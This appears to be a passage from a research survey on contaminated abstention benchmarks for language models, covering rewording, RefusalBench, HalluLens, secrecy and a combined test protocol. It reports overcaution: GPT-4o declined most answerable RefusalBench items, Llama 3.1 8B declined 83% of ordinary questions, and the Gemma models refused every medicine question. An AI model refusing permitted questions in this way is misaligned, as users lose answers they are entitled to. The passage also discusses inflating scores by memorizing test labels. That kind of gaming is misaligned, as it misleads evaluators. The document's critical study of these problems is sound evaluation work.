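| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.884 | 0.806 | 0.995 | 0.710 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| MPA, a combination of several changes | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.957 | 0.871 |

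Replacing words with synonyms made no difference on TruthfulQA. MPA adds background to a question, rewords it and changes the answer options. It raised resistance by only 4 points and changed the clean models' results on 28% of the questions. None of the 16 meaning-preserving methods was significantly better than leaving the test unchanged on all five tests.

Translation into Chinese blocked nearly all of the effect on RepLiQA and none of it on TruthfulQA, possibly because RepLiQA's facts are invented. A model can therefore gain little except by memorizing particular answers, and those memories may be tied to English. Training on TruthfulQA could also teach a model what true answers tend to look like, for instance that they often contain a negation, which would still help in another language. Sun and colleagues trained on the whole test, so their results can't separate memorizing answers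 from learning such patterns. RepLiQA's high fidelity is also less impressive than it looks, since the clean models probably got most of its questions wrong in any wording.

Writing a different question based on the original worked much better against leaks. On MMLU, four such methods had resistance between 0.91 and 0.97 after a light leak, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.70. One method turned a question about the products of a simple acid-base reaction into the much harder task of comparing that reaction with others.

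### Edits that change the label by accident

Rewording is riskier for abstention tests than for ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues report that MPA rewrote the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" to ask about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. In an abstention test, the original question would be unanswerable because it names no country, but the rewrite would be answerable. If the builders kept the old label, a model that correctly answered 18 would lose credit.

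Overall averages can hide errors like this. Hou and colleagues studied methods that leave the test unchanged and suppress memorized text while the model generates its response. One method, LNE-blocking, brought Llama 2's average accuracy on GSM8K to within 2.4 points of the clean model's. But the difference from the clean model on individual questions was still 0.29, compared with 0.33 without treatment, because the method lowered some success rates too far and left others too high. A reworded abstention test could likewise restore the expected abstention rate while giving wrong results on many individual items.

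Their own method, RailCap, did best, with a difference of 0.19. Whenever the last four tokens match part of the model's most likely response, RailCap lowers the probability of that response's next token to that of the second most likely token. This would probably do little for abstention, because a model that begins with "I don't know" has abstained before RailCap has four tokens to match.

### RefusalBench

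Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, generate unanswerable items by damaging answerable ones. A language model takes a question with its passage and follows one of 176 editing instructions, which cover six kinds of uncertainty. Three of them are ambiguity, missing information and premises that the passage contradicts. The other three are:

- **Contradiction:** the passage gives two incompatible facts, such as revenues of both $10 million and $12 million.
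- **Wrong level of detail:** for example, the question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries.
- **Opinion or prediction:** the question asks for a judgment that facts can't settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful.

Each kind of edit has three intensities. A low-intensity edit introduces a flaw that a careful reader can resolve, so the model should still answer. At medium and high intensities, the model should abstain. The test therefore measures unnecessary abstention on items that look similar to the unanswerable ones.

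Four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Nova Pro) each write edits, and all four check every edit against seven criteria. An item enters the test only if all four approve it. This process produced 1,600 single-passage items, based on 100 questions from Natural Questions, and 1,506 multi-document items, based on 100 questions from the GaRAGe dataset.

One expert checked 180 items from each set and approved 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones. If those rates hold across the full sets, about 110 single-passage items and 176 multi-document items are faulty. The single-passage rate is about the same as for SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable items. Muhamed and colleagues compare their rates favourably with the agreement between human annotators on older datasets, but one expert's approval rate is a different measure from agreement.

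The models had to either answer or give a code for why they abstained. The table gives averages across models, in percent.

| Flaw in the item | Abstained, one passage | Gave the right reason, one passage | Abstained, several documents | Gave the right reason, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50 | 31 | 68 | 38 |
| Contradiction | 88 | 83 | 56 | 42 |
| Missing information | 89 | 88 | 43 | 29 |
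| False premise | 96 | 53 | 88 | 53 |
| Wrong level of detail | 94 | 8 | 47 | 3 |
| Opinion or prediction | 91 | 50 | 67 | 26 |
| Low intensity, still answerable | 34 | – | 46 | – |

The paper's main score, refusal accuracy, requires the model to give the right reason for refusing. The best results were 73.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet on single passages and 47.4% for DeepSeek-R1 on several documents. Scores are considerably higher if any abstention counts. For example, the models abstained on 94% of the single-passage items with the wrong level of detail, but they usually said that information was missing, which is a reasonable description of the problem.

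Unnecessary abstention was also common. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable single-passage items but declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Is the memorization measured?

Muhamed and colleagues state that models memorize the items of fixed tests, and they generate new items mainly for this reason. They assume this memorization without measuring it. Their experiments cover the quality of the generated items, the models' patterns of abstention, and the effects of size and training. Measuring memorization would require comparing abstention on exposed items with abstention on matched fresh ones.

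The two released sets also become fixed tests once they are public. A tester gets fresh items only by running the generator again, and even then the base questions stay the same unless the tester replaces them too. A model that remembers the answer to a base question might give it even after the edit. This may be more likely in the single-passage set, because the researchers kept only base questions that all their leading models had answered correctly.

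Requiring every model to give the accepted answer also affects the quality of the questions, because the filter will keep loosely worded ones and drop those that a more careful model declines to answer. In the paper's main example, the question is when the East India Company took control of India. The passage says only that the company "gained a foothold in India in 1611", and the accepted answer is 1611. A foothold is not control, so a strict reader could have abstained on the original question.

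The requirement for unanimous approval is also weaker than it sounds, because much of the filtering reflects one model's judgment. Claude 4 Sonnet was the strictest and approved only 38% of Nova Pro's multi-document edits, while Nova Pro approved at least 99% of every model's edits in both sets.

Claude 4 Sonnet, which got the highest score, also wrote a quarter of the single-passage items and judged the responses to them. This could have given it an advantage, but it was the strictest judge of the multi-document edits and scored only 36.1% on that set.

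### What the error bound covers

Muhamed and colleagues support their case with a theorem about how far a test score can stray from the ability it should measure. Let *n* be the number of items in a fixed test and *e* the error a tester will tolerate. The *drift*, *D*, is the largest change over time in the model's average score on the whole population of relevant questions. If *D* is smaller than *e*, the chance that the fixed test is ever wrong by more than *e* is at most

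2 exp(−2*n*(*e* − *D*)²)

With 1,600 items and a tolerance of 5 points (*e* = 0.05), the bound is about 0.0007 if there is no drift and 0.56 if *D* is 0.03. Once *D* passes about 0.035, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

The paper attributes drift to models memorizing test items, but its mathematics keeps the model's score on each question fixed and lets the population of questions change, as it might if people started asking about new subjects. Memorization instead changes the model's scores on particular questions while the population stays the same.

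Suppose a model recognizes 70% of unanswerable questions and then memorizes the labels of all 1,600 unanswerable items in a test. Its abstention rate on those items rises to 100%, while its rate on other unanswerable questions stays at 70%. The population hasn't changed, so *D* is zero, and the formula gives a chance of at most 0.0007 that the test is wrong by more than 5 points, even though it is actually wrong by 30 points.

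The formula fails here because its proof assumes the test is a random sample chosen independently of the model, which isn't true if the model was trained on the items. Fresh items restore this assumption, which is a good reason to regenerate a test. But the formula can't be used to estimate how much error memorization causes in a fixed test.

The proof also assumes that the items are independent. RefusalBench's single-passage set has 16 items for each base question, and a model that misreads one version may well misread the others. If results on items from the same base question had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,600 items would give roughly as much information as 400 independent ones. The bound with no drift would then be about 0.27 instead of 0.0007.

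For a regenerated test with *m* new items in each round, the theorem adds up the risk from every round:

(number of rounds) × 2 exp(−2*m**e*²)

This bound has no drift term, but it grows with the number of rounds because each new sample could be unrepresentative. With 1,600 items per round and the same tolerance, it is about 0.007 after 10 rounds and 0.07 after 100. Keeping the total risk below 5% would take about 740 items for a single round and about 1,660 per round for 100 rounds. Producing that many items takes little work if a program writes them and nobody checks them, but a lot if people have to review each one.

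### Questions about things that don't exist

HalluLens takes a simpler approach by asking about invented things. Bang and colleagues create the names in two ways. One, used for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, is a program that mixes words from real names and checks that the result isn't in a database of real ones. This gives 8,000 items, such as a request for information about the animal "Penapis lusitanica".

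For businesses, events and products, two language models propose names, a third combines them, and a web search checks that nothing matches. Three sets of 650 items use these names. The model under test should decline to describe the named business, event or product, and another model judges whether it did. The judge agreed with people on 94.8% of 440 responses.

The paper reports how often each model wrongly accepts that the thing exists, so the abstention rates below are 100% minus that figure. The last column comes from a separate HalluLens test with 5,000 generated questions answerable from Wikipedia.

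| Model | Abstains on mixed names | Abstains on invented businesses, events and products | Unnecessary abstention on Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5% | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2% | 93.4% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 39.5% | 86.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% | 81.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.1% | 85.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% | 22.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models in the study abstained less often on the mixed names. (The paper says at one point that the other names were harder, but its table shows the reverse.) All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

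Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of ordinary questions (last column), so a general tendency to decline could explain most of its high score on invented names. GPT-4o's 81% on invented businesses, events and products is more informative, because GPT-4o rarely declined ordinary questions.

A fairer comparison would put real but obscure species in the same prompts as the invented ones. The real species could come from the database the program uses to check the names.

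The two Gemma models also declined every question about medicines, real or invented. This receives a perfect score on the test, but it doesn't show that the models can tell real medicines from invented ones. Without the medicines, the abstention rate of Gemma 2 9B on mixed names falls from 41% to 22%.

Scores stayed fairly stable when Bang and colleagues generated the tests again. On the Wikipedia questions, the rate of unnecessary abstention had an average standard deviation of 0.64 points across three versions. Models do worse on obscure subjects, so to keep the versions comparable, each draws 500 pages from each of ten levels of prominence. For the invented names, the researchers report that the models' ranking was consistent across the three versions.

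Names generated by Llama 3.1 405B fooled both GPT-4o and Llama itself more often than names from the other generators did, so the researchers combined names from three models. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as a generator did not change the ranking of the three models they compared.

### Learning the generator

New items prevent a model from using memorized labels, but a developer can still train on the generator's output. HalluLens has ten ways of asking about an invented thing, and the correct response is always to abstain. A model trained on thousands of these prompts might learn to abstain whenever an unfamiliar name appears in a familiar sentence.

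Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this risk for RefusalBench but consider it less serious than memorized items, because the model would still have to apply what it learned to new questions and passages. However, surface cues can also work on new items, as they did for the probe in Know2Guess, so a model could succeed on them without having learned to judge questions. Developers of a generated test should therefore run a shallow probe on each new version.

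Other generators change the difficulty so much that a lower score is hard to interpret. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,170 questions about images and alters the text and pictures to provoke mistakes, with changes that include irrelevant background, extra conditions and false claims of authority. A search procedure or a trained agent picks the changes that work best. The average prompt length rises from 122 to 2,042.

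Models hallucinate more on the altered questions. The researchers argue that models have effectively memorized fixed tests, but longer and deliberately confusing prompts could explain the increase without any memorization.

Their results on the unaltered questions give a more direct reason for doubt. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 98% of the items where it should have declined, and five LLaVA models failed on all of them, so memorized labels can't have been raising those scores much.

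### Keeping the questions secret

A hidden test protects against leaks as long as nobody trains on it. A late release protects temporarily, because a model can't have learned labels from a test released after its training data ended. Sun and colleagues relied on this when they chose RepLiQA, which was released on December 9, 2024. Because of that date and because its facts are invented, they could treat all ten of their models as clean. That assumption is no longer safe for models with training data from 2025 or 2026.

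Regular updates can extend the protection. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard tests whether models add unsupported claims when they summarize a document. According to Bang and colleagues, the company keeps changing both the documents and the model that scores the summaries. These changes make scores from different dates hard to compare, since a difference could come from the model under test, the documents or the scoring model. This leaderboard measures hallucination rather than abstention, but a regularly updated abstention test would have the same problem.

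Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders discovered doubtful labels in MediQ and wrong reference answers in TruthfulQA because they could read the items. If those tests had been hidden, a model whose answer differed from a wrong label would simply have lost credit. Outsiders also have to trust that the organization running a hidden test wrote good questions, labelled them correctly and didn't share them with a developer it works with.

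Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions, but not the labels, to its developer's servers. The developer could keep the questions and have people or another model label them. After one evaluation, a hidden test is therefore secret only if the developer agrees not to use the questions and keeps to the agreement.

New questions can also be expensive. The 448 science questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each, and Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 budget for its questions. Most abstention items need less expertise, but someone still has to confirm that each one has no answer.

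### A protocol that combines the remedies

A tester can learn more by combining these kinds of items than by relying on one of them. No published study seems to have used the full combination on an abstention test. It would work as follows:

1. Before releasing a new test, hold back a random share of the items. For a test that is already public, write new items by the same method.
2. Reword the published and unpublished items by the same procedure.
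3. Make an answerable version of every unanswerable item by adding the missing fact or correcting the premise, again by the same procedure for both groups. Leave out items whose answer nobody knows.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the labels whether each item can be answered, and discard those on which they disagree. Don't let the models under test decide which items to keep.
5. Give every model all the items with the same prompt, and report the abstention rate for each group separately.

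Here is an invented result:

| Abstention rate | Published items | Unpublished items |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 90% | 78% |
| Reworded | 84% | 76% |
| Edited to be answerable | 11% | 5% |

In the original wording, the model's abstention rate is 12 points higher on published items than on unpublished ones. Rewording lowers the rate by 6 points on published items and 2 points on unpublished ones, so 4 of the 12 points depend on the exact wording. The other 8 points remain after rewording (84% compared with 76%). The bottom row also suggests label memorization, because the model wrongly abstains more often on repaired published items than on repaired unpublished ones.

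If the tester wrote the unpublished items later instead of holding back a random share, some or all of the 8 points could come from a difference in difficulty.

The test needs to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between abstention rates of 80% and 70%, a tester needs about 290 unanswerable items in each group. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% takes about 1,100 per group. At GPQA's price, 290 unpublished items would cost about $78,000, not counting the cost of rewording or checking them.

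The tester should add a smaller set of answerable and unanswerable items, written in a different way and ideally by different people, to catch cues that the published and unpublished items share. Removing items with obvious cues would also help.

The tester can reduce the need for trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of the hidden file before the evaluation. This short code is computed from the file and would no longer match if anyone changed a question or a label. After a fixed period, such as a year, the tester releases the file so that outsiders can confirm the fingerprint and check the labels. The tester then creates a new hidden set and uses the released items as the published group in the next round.
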